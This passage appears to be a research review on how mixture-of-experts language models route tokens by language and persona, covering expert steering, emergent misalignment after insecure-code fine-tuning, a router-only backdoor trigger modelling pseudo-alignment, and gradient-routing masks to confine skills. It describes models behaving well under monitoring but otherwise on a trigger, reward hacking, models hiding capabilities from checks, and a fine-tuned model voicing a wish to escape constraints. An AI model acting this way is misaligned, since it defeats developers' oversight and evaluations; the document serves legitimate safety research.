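The small effect in the middle layers is harder to interpret, because languages have fewer exclusive experts there, so the researchers had fewer to bar. But the number of experts can't explain everything, since English and Chinese had the most exclusive experts and lost little, perhaps because the model has many other experts that can process them.

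If personas affected routing the way languages do, a villain might change which early experts process its manner of speech and which late experts produce its words, but use the same middle-layer experts for chemistry as the assistant. Personas probably affect routing less than languages do, because two English-speaking characters share nearly all their tokens, while Swahili and English texts share few.

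### Shifting the routing without owning experts

These results suggest how a persona could change a model's routing without having any experts of its own. The vector $p$ that a persona adds to the hidden state changes the choice between two experts only where it shifts their relative router scores enough to overcome the original lead (see the first section). A modest $p$ would leave most tokens with most of their original experts and send some tokens to experts that already process other kinds of text.

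The section on load balancing showed that an expert can be used more heavily for a persona than for other speakers and still process mostly other speakers' tokens. If an expert processes 20% of a villain's tokens and 10% of everyone else's, and the villain produces 1% of the text, only about 2% of the tokens the expert processes are the villain's.

Lasy and colleagues make the same point about an expert that often runs on Spanish. Over a broader range of text, Spanish would be only a small part of what it processes. A label like "the Spanish expert" or "the villain's expert" would describe the experimenter's comparison better than it describes the expert.

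Small routing changes also accumulate across layers. If a persona changes the top expert for 10% of tokens in each layer, independently of the other layers, then $0.9^9$, or 39%, of tokens keep the same path through nine layers, and 0.6% keep it through the 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. Nearly every token could follow a different path for the villain than for the assistant, even if the two share a top expert for 90% of tokens in each layer. Changes in neighbouring layers are probably related, however, which would preserve more paths.

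Even with identical routing, the persona could change what happens inside the experts. The chosen experts receive the whole hidden state, including the part that doesn't affect routing, so $p$ could activate different neurons in them. If a villain had a skill of its own, the skill might be stored in neurons scattered across many shared experts. Counting which experts ran wouldn't reveal it, and switching those experts off would also damage the assistant.

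## Experiments on persona-like behaviour in expert models, 2025 and 2026

Besides observing which experts run, researchers in 2025 and 2026 tuned models to follow users' preferences, forced tokens through chosen experts, fine-tuned models on harmful examples, and trained routers to respond to a trigger. In some of these experiments, the choice of experts clearly changed what the model wrote. But the behaviour usually involved a request, a format or a planted response, and no team compared the experts that two characters use for the same task.

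### User preferences mapped to experts

Islam and colleagues tuned OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral to follow users' preferences, then looked for the experts involved. Each training conversation began with a system message, an instruction before the user's question. It described a group of users' preferences for style, background knowledge, informativeness and harmlessness.

The team first trained only the routers, then trained only the experts that the adjusted routers selected most often in each layer. They worked in this order because load balancing discourages experts from specialising during the original training. The results therefore describe experts after tuning designed to concentrate preferences in a few of them, and a model without this tuning may have nothing similar.

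To see what the tuning had changed, the team trained a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns one list of features for two models at once. Each feature $j$ has one direction for the tuned model, $d_j^{\text{ft}}$, and another for the original, $d_j^{\text{base}}$. The lengths of the two directions show which model the feature mainly belongs to:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\|d_j^{\text{ft}}\| - \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|}{\max\left(\|d_j^{\text{ft}}\|, \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|\right)} + 1\right)$$

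A feature that is equally strong in both models scores 0.5. The team attributed a feature to the tuning if it scored at least 0.9, meaning its direction was at least five times as long in the tuned model. They examined one layer per model, chosen mainly because tuning had changed its routing a lot. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, 157 of 65,536 features met this threshold, and the other two models had similarly few.

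The team then linked each feature to experts by ranking the experts by how much more often the router selected them on tokens where the feature was active than on other tokens. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, they used 400 passages per feature and kept only the top expert in each layer. Distinctiveness, defined as one minus the average overlap between the experts of different features, was 0.94. Stability, which measures how well the choice of expert agrees when the passages are resampled, was 0.81.

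The distinctiveness score of 0.94 is lower than random assignment would give. With one expert per feature, it means that 6% of pairs of features share an expert. If the team had assigned each feature to one of the 128 experts at random, under 1% of pairs would share one, and the score would be 0.99. About 15 experts serving ten or so features each would give a score of 0.94.

Stability is better evidence of a real link between a feature's tokens and a particular expert, because random assignments would almost never agree with each other. Islam and colleagues call the stability very high when they present it but moderate in their list of limitations. They also searched for the number of passages and experts that gave good values on both scores, so the published figures probably make the method look slightly better than it is.

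### A request or a speaker

In OLMoE, 85% of the preference features are active mainly on the system message, before the model starts its reply. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, 82% are. Because the team chose each feature's experts from the tokens on which the feature was active, most of these experts are linked to the wording of the request in the system message. Different experts could later produce the formal or friendly reply. Mixtral is an exception, with 41% of its features active mainly in the reply.

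One feature in Qwen3-30B-A3B responds to the reader's level of expertise. It is active on words such as "audience", "familiarity" and "advanced", and 52% of the tokens that activate it go to expert 101 in layer 25. That expert could just handle vocabulary about readers, much as an expert in OLMoE handles family words. If so, it would also process "audience" in a marketing report, whoever was speaking. A simple check would be to put the same words in a passage that makes no request.

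The descriptions of the features are also uncertain. A language model described each feature, and a scorer used the description to tell 20 passages that activated the feature from 20 that didn't. The average F1 scores were 0.65 for OLMoE, 0.63 for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 0.70 for Mixtral. Always answering "active" would again give 0.67. Scores were much higher for the strongest activations, at 0.81 to 0.88.

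In a separate test, Islam and colleagues examined whether individual neurons could distinguish between kinds of reply, such as formal and casual ones. Neurons in experts did this better than neurons in dense models that use a similar number of parameters per token. But formal and casual replies contain different words, and the expert models had more candidates to choose from, as in the tests by Herbst and colleagues.

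They then took the untuned models and, for one type of preference at a time, raised the router scores of the associated experts by two standard deviations. This brought the models' next-word predictions closer to those of the tuned models than boosting the same number of random experts did, so the selected experts influence the output in a relevant direction.

The paper's introduction also calls these experts necessary for personalised behaviour, which boosting them can't show. If several experts can each make a reply more formal, boosting any of them might work, and the model could lose one without losing the behaviour. The team would have had to remove the experts to test necessity. They also grouped the experts by type of preference, so "style" experts could serve both formal and casual replies. A persona with its own machinery would need experts that serve only one of those styles.

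### Forcing tokens onto another path

*What MoE Routing Controls* (Athmaram, Rao and Ma, 2026) tested whether a path through the experts can change what a model writes. The study builds on Ye, Yuan and Sharkey's finding that a colon takes different paths depending on its function. Its main model was Qwen3-30B-A3B.

To construct a path, the researchers ran a few example tokens through the model, noted the highest-scoring expert in each layer for each token, and took the most common one at each layer. While the model generated text, they added 8 to the router score of each expert on the path. Each layer then ran its expert from the path along with seven others that the router chose as usual. Adding 8 to a score multiplies the expert's weight relative to the others by $e^8$, or about 3,000, so the chosen expert also dominated the layer's output.

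In the clearest test, the model completed Python code in which a colon introduces a type, such as "int". The team steered the colon and the tokens after it onto the path used for a colon in a clock time. The share of digits in the output rose from 0.087 to 0.792, while a random path with the same boost gave 0.018. The continuations were mostly strings such as "188108824081" rather than times of day, so the path seems to have made the model write digits without conveying the idea of a clock.

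Paths for topics had a weaker effect. The team built a religion path from Chinese words and applied it to 60 neutral English openings, such as "Let me tell you about". The probability of English religious words rose from about 0.1% to 0.8%, which was 7.1 times its value under a random path. For a held-out list of religious words, it was 12.4 times the random-path value. Chinese and English words share no tokens, so the model wasn't just repeating the words that defined the path. But the text it wrote hardly changed. Similarly, a money path raised the probability of money words to 3.6 times the random-path value, but their share of the text stayed near 1%.

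The controls make it unlikely that just any strong disturbance would have had the same effect. The religion path had a larger effect than any of 30 random paths, and a larger effect than experts matched to the religion experts for how often they run or for the size of their output. However, the boost gave each target expert a weight of about 0.96, while a top expert normally has about 0.42. At 0.42, the religion experts still made religious words 3.5 times as likely as usual, but at 0.125, an equal share among eight experts, the effect disappeared.

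Athmaram and colleagues suspected that digits persist because each digit makes another more likely. They tested this by forcing the path for only some of the 12 generated tokens.

| Tokens forced onto the clock-time path | Share of digits in the output |
|---|---|
| None | 0.085 |
| First only | 0.21 |
| First four | 0.60 |
| All after the fourth | 0.41 |
| All | 0.79 |

Forcing the routing for four tokens had most of the effect of forcing it for all twelve, which supports their explanation. A persona might behave in the same way, since one threatening sentence makes another more likely. If so, routing a few tokens through the right experts could start a villain's speech, and the text already written would then keep it going whichever experts the router chose. Nobody has tested this by forcing a model to use a villain's routing.

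The results also vary widely by subject and model. Only three of the nine subjects responded, religion and money strongly and law weakly, and the team couldn't explain why. The path for nature made religious words more likely and words about nature less likely. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the religion path didn't make religious words more likely; they appeared at 0.2 times the random level. Athmaram and colleagues suggest that the model's shared experts and finely divided routing prevent any subject from being concentrated in a single expert. In OLMoE, digits increased only after the team kept the experts' total weight at its normal level, and even then only 4 of 40 outputs began with a valid time.

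The researchers also ran one removal test, using prompts about religion and clock times. They switched off a single expert from the relevant path in one layer and found no reliable difference from switching off a matched expert. The model may compensate for one missing expert, and its answers about time were already 99.98% certain, so a drop would have been hard to detect. The researchers have not yet removed a whole path. Forcing a path shows that it can produce an effect, but the model may normally produce the same effect in another way.

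### Emergent misalignment and the number of experts

Emergent misalignment offers a different kind of test. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) found that models fine-tuned to write insecure code misbehaved on unrelated subjects, though they typically continued to refuse explicitly harmful requests. If a model's experts were well separated, a villainous persona like the one in GPT-4o might stay confined to the experts that process code. (Refusal doesn't seem to depend on a small, separate set of experts either: *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts* (2026) describes expert use in Mixtral as broad and long-tailed.)

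The argument for confinement is that an expert the router doesn't select for a token contributes nothing to the prediction, so training on that token leaves the expert unchanged. Fine-tuning on insecure code should then change the experts that process the most code, and a question about friendship might largely avoid them. But thousands of code examples will reach nearly every expert at least occasionally, and fine-tuning usually adjusts the shared attention layers as well.

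*Emergent Misalignment in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, a NeurIPS 2025 workshop paper, reports a result that supports confinement. Researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral on insecure code and unsafe medical advice. The sparser models, which run a smaller share of their experts for each token, became less misaligned than the others. The researchers suggest using sparsity to contain misalignment.

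Three models are weak evidence of a trend, because they would fall in the predicted order one time in six even if sparsity had no effect. Qwen3-30B-A3B, the sparsest of the three, also uses the fewest parameters per token, and Mixtral uses the most, so the number of active parameters could explain the result instead. Differences in how the three companies trained their models could also explain it.

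The same researchers also fine-tuned only specific experts on the harmful data. This studies confinement more directly because it leaves attention unchanged. To show that a misaligned persona was confined, researchers would have to find that the model misbehaves when the altered experts run and behaves normally when they don't.

A hackathon project in January 2026 tested Nemotron 3 Nano, an Nvidia model with about 30 billion parameters. It combines experts with attention and Mamba layers, which pass on earlier text in compressed form. After fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers at most 0.6% of the time. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) puts the rate for GPT-4o at roughly 20%. But the project trained the model only once under each condition and judged most of the saved versions by keywords and by hand. It also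 had no version of Nemotron without experts for comparison, so something other than the experts could explain the low rate.

### Larger models and other explanations

Larger expert models do become misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on secure or insecure code, with two runs of each, and compared how the two versions completed 240 neutral sentence openings. The DeepSeek-V3.1 version trained on insecure code completed a sentence about betrayal by a trusted person with a threat at gunpoint, while the version trained on secure code wrote only that it would end the friendship.

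The table shows six of the models that have experts. The share of parameters in use comes from the developers' published sizes.

| Model | Total parameters | Share in use per token | Runs with emergent misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671B | 6% | 2 of 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671B | 6% | 1 of 2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235B | 9% | 2 of 2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117B | 4% | 0 of 2 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30B | 10% | 1 of 2 |
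| gpt-oss-20b | 21B | 17% | 0 of 2 |

Of the 12 open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became misaligned in both runs. DeepSeek-V3.1 is among the sparsest of the 12, so sparsity doesn't reliably protect against misalignment. Sparsity isn't clearly harmful either, because gpt-oss-120b uses the smallest share of its parameters and showed no effect.

Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that size matters more than architecture. Across the 12 models and GPT-4o, the correlation between total size and misalignment was 0.67. However, all the open models they studied above 200 billion parameters have experts, so they couldn't compare large expert models with equally large dense ones. The three models in the workshop study all have fewer than 50 billion parameters, and Schreiber and Goldstein found no model of that size, dense or not, that became misaligned in both runs. Size alone could therefore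 explain a low rate in a small expert model. When trained on reckless medical advice instead of code, all 12 models they tested became misaligned.

In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) obtained similar results with two large expert models. On a scale from 0 to 100, fine-tuning on insecure code lowered the alignment score of Qwen3-235B from 93 to 61 and that of the still sparser Qwen3.5-397B from 89 to 54. Fine-tuning on secure code lowered the scores only to 82 and 84. Some of the decline may reflect garbled answers, since both kinds of fine-tuning also made both models much less coherent.

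The choice of training data can also produce a null result in dense models, which have no experts. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports that fine-tuning on insecure code misaligned a coding version of Qwen with 32 billion parameters but not the ordinary version, both of which are dense. Fine-tuning on harmful advice instead misaligned models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* reports that the breadth of the misbehaviour also depended on whether the researchers adjusted all the parameters or only a small added set.

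A model that scores low for misalignment on the standard questions may still misbehave in particular contexts. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good behaviour. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to eight standard questions. When a system prompt made the conversation resemble the coding examples, substantial misalignment returned on two of them. The researchers report a similar result for DeepSeek-V3.1.

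If a villainous persona were confined to code experts, we would expect this kind of pattern, in which it appears mainly around code. In the Nemotron project, the fully fine-tuned model expressed a wish to be free of constraints in nine of 10,800 answers, eight of them in a structured data format. But a context-dependent change in the shared hidden state would explain both results equally well. Distinguishing between these explanations would require recording which experts run when the misbehaviour returns, then switching them off.

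### A trigger that works through one expert

*Routing-Mediated Structural Pseudo-Alignment in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, from a 2026 ICML workshop, reports the strongest evidence from experiments that remove experts. The researchers wanted to model the worry that an AI system could appear well behaved under training or monitoring but act on a different objective on other inputs. They froze all of OLMoE's experts and fine-tuned only its routers to produce a target behaviour whenever the input contained a trigger.

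After this training, the model showed the target behaviour on about 99.8% of inputs with the trigger, and it was as accurate as before on ordinary inputs. The researchers then masked the expert in each layer that routing most favoured when the trigger was present, which disabled 16 of OLMoE's 1,024 experts. The target behaviour fell to an average of about 23% across eight training runs. Masking matched experts instead had little effect. Working through the layers one at a time, the researchers traced most of the effect to a single expert in layer 2.

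Because the experts were frozen, they must already have contained what the target behaviour needed from them. Training changed only when they ran and how much weight they had. Even without the contaminated training, the trigger sent tokens along the same route, but that route didn't produce the target behaviour. A small change in routing can therefore give an input access to a behaviour that the model otherwise doesn't display. The behaviour may not have been stored in the layer-2 expert, however, because an expert that early might mainly recognise the trigger and pass that information on, much as the early Swahili experts seem to help the model read Swahili.

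The model still learned one response to one trigger, because the researchers rewarded exactly that combination, and this falls short of a persona. A persona has traits that show in answers on many subjects, and a user can bring one up with a description that is new to the model. A trigger is also much easier for a router to use, because the same signal appears every time, whereas a villain may be recognisable only from a description several paragraphs earlier. A similar mask would be evidence about personas only if the model expressed the same character on new subjects without the trigger words.

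### The same task with a different persona

No known published study compares the experts two personas use for the same words, as *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* did for translations of the same passages. Several teams have used parts of such a design.

*Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) has the tightest control over the prompt. It gave models the same multiple-choice questions under identities that differed by a single token. It then used activation patching, which copies internal values from one run into another, to find which parts of the network carry the difference. But the models were dense, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, so there was no routing to measure.

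*How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) compares answers to the same task with and without a persona. It measures qualities such as the depth of the expert content and how well the model follows instructions, but not what happens inside the model.

Costa and Vicente came closer, because two of their four main models are mixture-of-experts models. They had each model answer the same 30 questions about moral values as 100 different characters. Training on insecure code also changed how the models played these characters. In GPT-4o, it raised the share of answers at the extreme ends of the scale from 19% to 73%, compared with 48% after training on secure code. Answers also varied more when they asked the same character the same question again. They detected no decline in general knowledge in any of the four models.

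This result counts against the simple view that fine-tuning adds or activates one villainous persona and leaves the others alone. Fine-tuning on secure code also made the answers less consistent, so some of the damage comes from fine-tuning itself. Costa and Vicente propose that insecure code also damages the machinery that keeps personas distinct. That machinery would have to be shared for the damage to affect so many personas at once.

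They looked for this damage in Qwen3-235B by recording its hidden states for 1,000 persona descriptions. From the variance $\lambda_i$ along each main direction, they calculated the effective number of directions in which the personas differ:

$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

The value is 4 if the personas vary equally along four directions, and close to 1 if nearly all the variation is along one. In the final layer, insecure code reduced the value by 10.5%, about 7 percentage points more than secure code did. Averaged over all 94 layers, the difference was half a percentage point. The researchers recorded hidden states, which would also influence the routers, but did not report which experts ran.

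*Persona Matters* (2026) controlled the persona directly by adding a direction for a personality trait to the hidden state near the middle of gpt-oss-20b, an expert model, and of two dense models. The models then wrote and graded short answers. The researchers evaluated the answers and grades but not the routing, so it remains unknown whether the added direction sent any tokens to different experts.

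## Whether a misaligned persona could be made to own or lack a capability

The mixture-of-experts design would let a developer reserve eight experts in every layer of a model for a villain's lines and never run them for anyone else. It is much less clear whether a skill such as programming would end up in those experts, or whether ordinary training would ever produce such a division on its own. Separating a persona's motives looks more feasible than separating its skills. A developer could also deny a persona a skill that the model has, but the barrier would be easier to get around than it first appears.

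### How a villain could come to own a skill

Once experts were separate, training would partly keep them so. The experts that received the villain's lines would do most of the learning from those lines, because training leaves unselected experts unchanged. Training text unique to the villain would also help. If one recognisable voice had written all the training posts about some kind of intrusion software, the experts that processed this voice might be the only ones to learn the subject.

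The persona would own the capability only by coincidence, though. The router might pick those experts because of the software rather than the persona's voice, and the assistant would then reach them as soon as a user asked about the same software. Load balancing also limits how exclusive experts can be to a rare persona.

A developer could avoid relying on coincidence by setting the masks of gradient routing according to the speaker. If $s_t$ is the speaker of token $t$ and $L_t$ is the error in predicting that token, the update rule becomes

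$$\theta_j \leftarrow \theta_j - \eta \sum_t m_j(s_t)\,\frac{\partial L_t}{\partial \theta_j}$$

where $m_j(s_t)$ is 1 if parameter $j$ may learn from that speaker and 0 if it may not. The mask has to cover more than the experts that process the villain's own words. Suppose a detective asks a question and the villain answers. Attention carries information from the question into the answer, so the error on the answer also produces an adjustment for the experts that processed the question. Unless the mask blocks this adjustment, the detective's experts learn from the villain.

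*Selective modularity*, a research agenda for gradient routing, proposes splitting the error into parts in this way and notes that each part needs its own backward pass, the computation that produces the gradients. A backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass, so a second one for every document would increase the computation needed for training by about two-thirds. The hoped-for results include generalist systems that lack selected capabilities, and versions of one model with different dispositions or capabilities, each available only to authorised users. These would be close to personas that own or lack skills, except that a developer would choose the version and it could not be changed through conversation.

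Masking updates during training determines only where the model stores a skill. For the misaligned persona to own that skill, the model must also keep that persona's experts inactive whenever it writes as any other persona.

### Why training would favour sharing

A hero and a villain usually appear in the same documents and need the same knowledge and skills. In a crime novel, the detective and the poisoner both have to understand how the poison works, speak English, know what a pharmacy is, and plan several steps ahead. If the model stored these abilities separately for each character, it would use twice the parameters to make the same predictions.

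A model that kept a separate copy of a capability for each persona would also learn each copy from less text. Suppose a model trains on a trillion tokens, 5% of them code, and villains write 0.1% of the code tokens. Shared experts would learn programming from 50 billion tokens, and the villain's own experts from 50 million. (These figures are invented, but any realistic ones would give a large gap.) The model would predict the villain's code better by using the shared experts, so ordinary training would push the router toward them.

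Marks and colleagues make a related argument about goal-directed behaviour. They expect deep learning to reuse mechanisms it already has, much as evolution adapted the same set of forelimb bones for different uses in different vertebrates. They are less sure this will still hold as developers expand the training that follows text prediction, and they cite a study in which small models fine-tuned on hard chess puzzles seemed to learn to solve them from scratch.

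If new skills do arise at that stage, the assistant is the persona most likely to own one. Marks and colleagues note that nearly all of this later training consists of conversations between a user and the assistant, so only the assistant would have practised the skill. A villain might lack it, at least at first. But the two personas would still share attention and the hidden state, and the training would not reward keeping the skill from other characters.

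Researchers disagree about how much extra compute imposed separation would take. A commenter on the forum post by Cloud and colleagues wasn't sure that methods like gradient routing could ever take less than ten times the compute of ordinary training, but thought combining them with DEMix might help. Shilov and colleagues later measured about 6% extra compute when they isolated biology, which is a favourable case because most other text doesn't require it. The *Selective modularity* agenda treats entanglement, in which wanted and unwanted abilities depend on the same computation, as a basic uncertainty for the whole approach. It also finds some hope in human expertise, since a pure mathematician may struggle to learn Python. But the mathematician still reads, plans and reasons with abilities that a programmer also uses, so the example supports separating narrow skills but not whole minds.

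### Owning a motive is easier than owning a skill

A motive can require much less machinery than a capability. A model that knows how to write both honest and rigged tests needs only something that makes it favour the rigged ones, and a single direction in the hidden state might be enough. Programming requires knowing the syntax of several languages and the behaviour of many libraries, and keeping track of what a program is doing.

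Ward and colleagues provide the best evidence that a tendency can be confined to a removable part of a network. They trained a model on arithmetic puzzles, confined its cheating to a set of added neurons, and then deleted that set. Afterward, the model solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before training. When they let both sets of neurons learn from everything and then deleted one, the model still cheated on about 22% of attempts, so the deletion worked only because they had controlled which neurons learned from the cheating. They also trained a 32-billion-parameter model on transcripts of stronger models that sometimes cheated. After the deletion, it never cheated, even with prompts designed to elicit cheating.

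The deleted neurons held a habit of taking a shortcut. The experiment gives no reason to think that they also held any programming skill, because a programmer who can write a proper test can also write one that always passes. A misaligned persona that arose by accident would have no neurons set aside for it.

In models without that arrangement, even motives don't seem to be confined to one place. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* reports that removing a misaligned persona's direction from a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice reduced broad misalignment from about 21% to about 10%, while removing a random direction left it near 22%. The persona's direction clearly matters, but about half of the misalignment remained without it. Intervening during training can also backfire. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that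 steering a model away from the persona direction during fine-tuning raised misalignment from about 24% to about 51%, apparently because training overcompensated for the steering.

### Characters who should know less than the model

People who simulate students or customers want personas that lack skills, but have found these hard to produce. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026) compares Norwegian pupils with six models told to answer as fifth-graders. The pupils got 69% of the answers right, while the models got between 96% and 99%. Random guessing would give 38%. One of the models, Mixtral-8x22B, is a mixture-of-experts model. It scored 96%, which is not meaningfully closer to the pupils' score than the dense Llama model's 97%.

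*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) reports that models struggle to "unknow" things to suit a persona, and calls the quality they lack nescience. Models trained only to predict text reproduce many typical human errors, but usually less often than people make them.

A persona's denial that it knows something is weak evidence that it doesn't. In *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* (2026), researchers told personas that they had never heard of certain real items. In 96 direct questions to each of two versions of GPT-5.6, the personas never claimed to know one. Yet they still rated well-regarded items higher than matched comparison items, by 0.29 and 0.39 on the study's measure, with confidence intervals well above zero. For badly regarded items, the effect was unclear.

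Some models keep a character's knowledge separate from their own in what they write. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (2026) gives models a scene containing something the character can't perceive, such as a sentence in a language the character doesn't speak. The researchers then change the hidden content and check whether the reply changes. Open-weight models used the hidden content in most replies, although most of these models could correctly identify what the character perceived. Most proprietary models kept to what the character could perceive, but a model can play ignorance well and still have the information.

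These experiments mostly test knowledge and reading, which almost any text requires, so programming might be easier to withhold. Still, the results make it unlikely that a persona loses access to a skill just because its description implies that it lacks that skill.

### A router that responds to the speaker

A router that responds to content will send Python tokens to the experts that process code, whether the model is writing as a villain or as the assistant. Routing could keep the villain persona from using that skill only if the choice of experts depended on the persona strongly enough to override the effect of the content.

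This dependence could come from training or from outside. Let $h$ be the hidden state without the persona, $p$ the persona's contribution to it, and $a$ a label naming the persona. The score of expert $i$ is then

$$r_i = w_i\cdot h + w_i\cdot p + b_{i,a}$$

The middle term is a dependence that the router has learned. The last term is a mask that the developer sets to zero if persona $a$ may use expert $i$ and to minus infinity if it may not.

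Suppose that on a line of Python, a programming expert scores 3 points above the level it needs to run, and the villain's persona lowers its score by 2. The expert still runs. On a less distinctive token, such as a word in a comment, it might score only 1 point above that level, and the persona would exclude it. The villain would lose some help with comments but keep most of its ability to write Python. The mask would exclude the expert no matter how much Python the text contained.

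Training is unlikely to produce a stronger dependence. Villains in stories and forum posts who program mostly write working code, so running the programming experts improves the prediction. Training would favor routing away from those experts only for characters whose text shows real incompetence, and even those characters might be pretending. Marks and colleagues imagine a character, Bob, who knows nothing about events after 2020. The model would need a mechanism to select Bob at the right moments, and they expect any such mechanism to be simple and perhaps unreliable in situations unlike those in training.

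Developers have already built masks set by a label, though for other purposes. *Neeko* (2024) gives each character its own LoRA block, a pair of small matrices whose product adjusts a larger, frozen matrix. The user normally names the character in the prompt, and a gate uses an embedding of that character's profile to activate the matching block. *MoRAgent* (2025) has separate blocks for reasoning, acting and summarising, and fixed rules activate only one of the three roles for each token.

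*MoRSE* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for teams of AI agents that comes closest to separating a speaker's role from its skills. Each agent has a role, such as merging earlier results or carrying out a step, and a label selects the expert for that role. A router that reads a description of the task then adds other experts, which all the roles share. If the roles were villain and assistant, the role expert could hold a persona's manner while the shared experts held programming, so the villain would have its own manner but lack none of the assistant's skills.

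All three designs add adjustments to a frozen model that every role uses. Activating a different block changes what is added to that model but removes nothing from it. A developer who wanted a persona to be unable to program would have to mask parts of the underlying model, which none of these systems does.

### How the barrier could fail

A mask that depends on speaker labels is only as good as the labels. Even labeling text by subject is hard to do accurately without a lot of effort. Shilov and colleagues cite a classifier for hazardous biology that caught 98% of the hazardous text, but only 44% of what it flagged was hazardous. Speakers would probably be harder to label, because novels leave out "he said" for half a page, narrators take on a character's voice, and a forum post may be sincere or a parody.

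Absorption, which lets gradient routing tolerate missing labels, works only if the designated parameters are active when the model trains on the unlabelled text. The *Selective modularity* agenda warns that if a gate has switched the designated module off, the rest of the network learns the material instead. Ownership therefore places conflicting requirements on the villain's experts. They have to be off for text that isn't labelled as the villain's, so that other speakers don't use them, but they have to be on to absorb the villain's unlabelled lines.

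A persona can also change in the middle of a reply. A label set at the start would still read "assistant" after the text had turned into a villain's speech. Labeling every token avoids this, but quotations make the labels ambiguous. If a villain whose programming experts are masked says "my programmer sent me this" and the programmer's code follows, whoever assigns the labels has to decide whether a programmer is now speaking. And if the assistant wrote a program earlier in the conversation, the villain can copy it through attention without using any programming expert.

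The model may also store the same skill in more than one place. Barring the misaligned persona from one group of programming experts does little if other experts, or the shared parts of the network, hold much of the same knowledge. *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* argues that a designated location removes the pressure to store things twice, because the model can always use what is already there when it meets unlabelled text. That is plausible while the location stays available, but if only one persona can use it, the pressure returns because the model has to predict every other speaker's text without it.

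Further training could also restore a skill. If routing alone keeps the villain from programming, the skill is intact, and retraining only the routers might be enough to reconnect it. Researchers produced a new behaviour that way in the OLMoE trigger experiment, without changing any expert. Deleting the programming experts would be a much stronger barrier, but it would also remove the skill from the assistant.

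Researchers often take fast relearning as a sign that the skill was there all along. The *Selective modularity* agenda objects that even a little fine-tuning might add a new capability, so the test could overestimate what a model can do without fine-tuning. A useful control would be to give the same training to a similar model that had never learned the skill. If the villain relearned programming from 1 million tokens and the control needed 90 million, the villain almost certainly had most of the skill already.

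### An invented example with two personas and two skills

A hypothetical model has 128 experts per layer and runs 8 of them for each token. A researcher suspects that one group of eight experts in each layer holds a villain persona's programming skill, and deletes those experts. Before and after the deletion, the researcher tests the villain and assistant personas on programming and chemistry, asking each for its best effort. All the numbers below are invented.

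| What is true of the model | Persona | Programming, before and after | Chemistry, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The villain owns programming | Villain | 70% → 10% | 66% → 64% |
| | Assistant | 12% → 11% | 68% → 67% |
| Both personas share programming | Villain | 70% → 10% | 66% → 64% |
| | Assistant | 74% → 12% | 68% → 67% |

The villain's scores are identical in the two cases, so a researcher who tested only the villain couldn't tell them apart. The difference of differences $D$ from the first section does. For programming it is

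$$D_{\text{owned}} = (70-10)-(12-11) = 59 \qquad D_{\text{shared}} = (70-10)-(74-12) = -2$$

For chemistry it is 1 in both cases. Each score comes from 200 separate test questions, so chance would typically move $D$ by about 5 points. That makes 59 a clear result and −2 indistinguishable from zero.

Testing a second skill helps distinguish the loss of one skill from general damage. If the deletion garbled the villain's speech, its programming score might fall from 70% to 40% and its chemistry score from 66% to 37%, while the assistant lost 1 point on each. $D$ would be 29 for programming, which alone would look like partial ownership, and 28 for chemistry. The difference between them is 1 point, compared with 58 in the case of real ownership.

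In the example, when the villain owns programming and no other persona has a copy, the assistant lacks it, which is why the assistant scores 12% before anything is deleted. A developer could create the reverse by starting from the shared case and masking the group for the villain only. With every expert still in place, the villain would score about 10% and the assistant 74%. Deleting the group would then leave the villain's score unchanged and lower the assistant's by 62 points, giving a $D$ of −62. The assistant would now own programming, even though the developer had not moved or retrained any parameters. Removing the mask would return the villain's score to 70%.

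### What either outcome would mean for risk

A villain persona that really lacked programming skill would be less dangerous for a model to play. Some users try to get around a model's safeguards by assigning it a new persona. If the mask worked, they would lose the skill they wanted as soon as the persona took effect. Developers could then let the model write convincing criminals for novelists without also giving users a criminal persona that can write malware.

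A mask based on persona labels protects only against misaligned personas that are easy to label, such as a villain with a name and a description. The copies of GPT-4o that became misaligned after fine-tuning were answering as the assistant, so such a mask would have left them every skill the assistant had. A mask that relied on a detector inside the model would do better, but only against misalignment that the detector recognised. Anyone who can download a model's parameters can also remove the mask.

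A villain that owned a skill would create a different problem, because developers mostly test the assistant and could miss the skill. In the invented example, asking the assistant a thousand more programming questions would still give a score near 12%. Penalising dangerous answers might make this worse. In a talk on the method of Cloud and colleagues, their co-author Alexander Turner argued that penalties can give a model an incentive to keep a capability but not show it in the situations that developers check. Owain Evans, one of the researchers who discovered emergent misalignment, makes a similar point about motives in an interview summarised by Qureshi. He says that common remedies may hide misalignment without removing it.

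Evans guesses that most sophisticated agency in models works through personas rather than through a hidden agent underneath. But he thinks behaviours such as reward hacking may reflect a drive to maximise reward that isn't fully part of the assistant persona. If so, a developer who catalogued every persona could still miss a drive that belongs to none of them.

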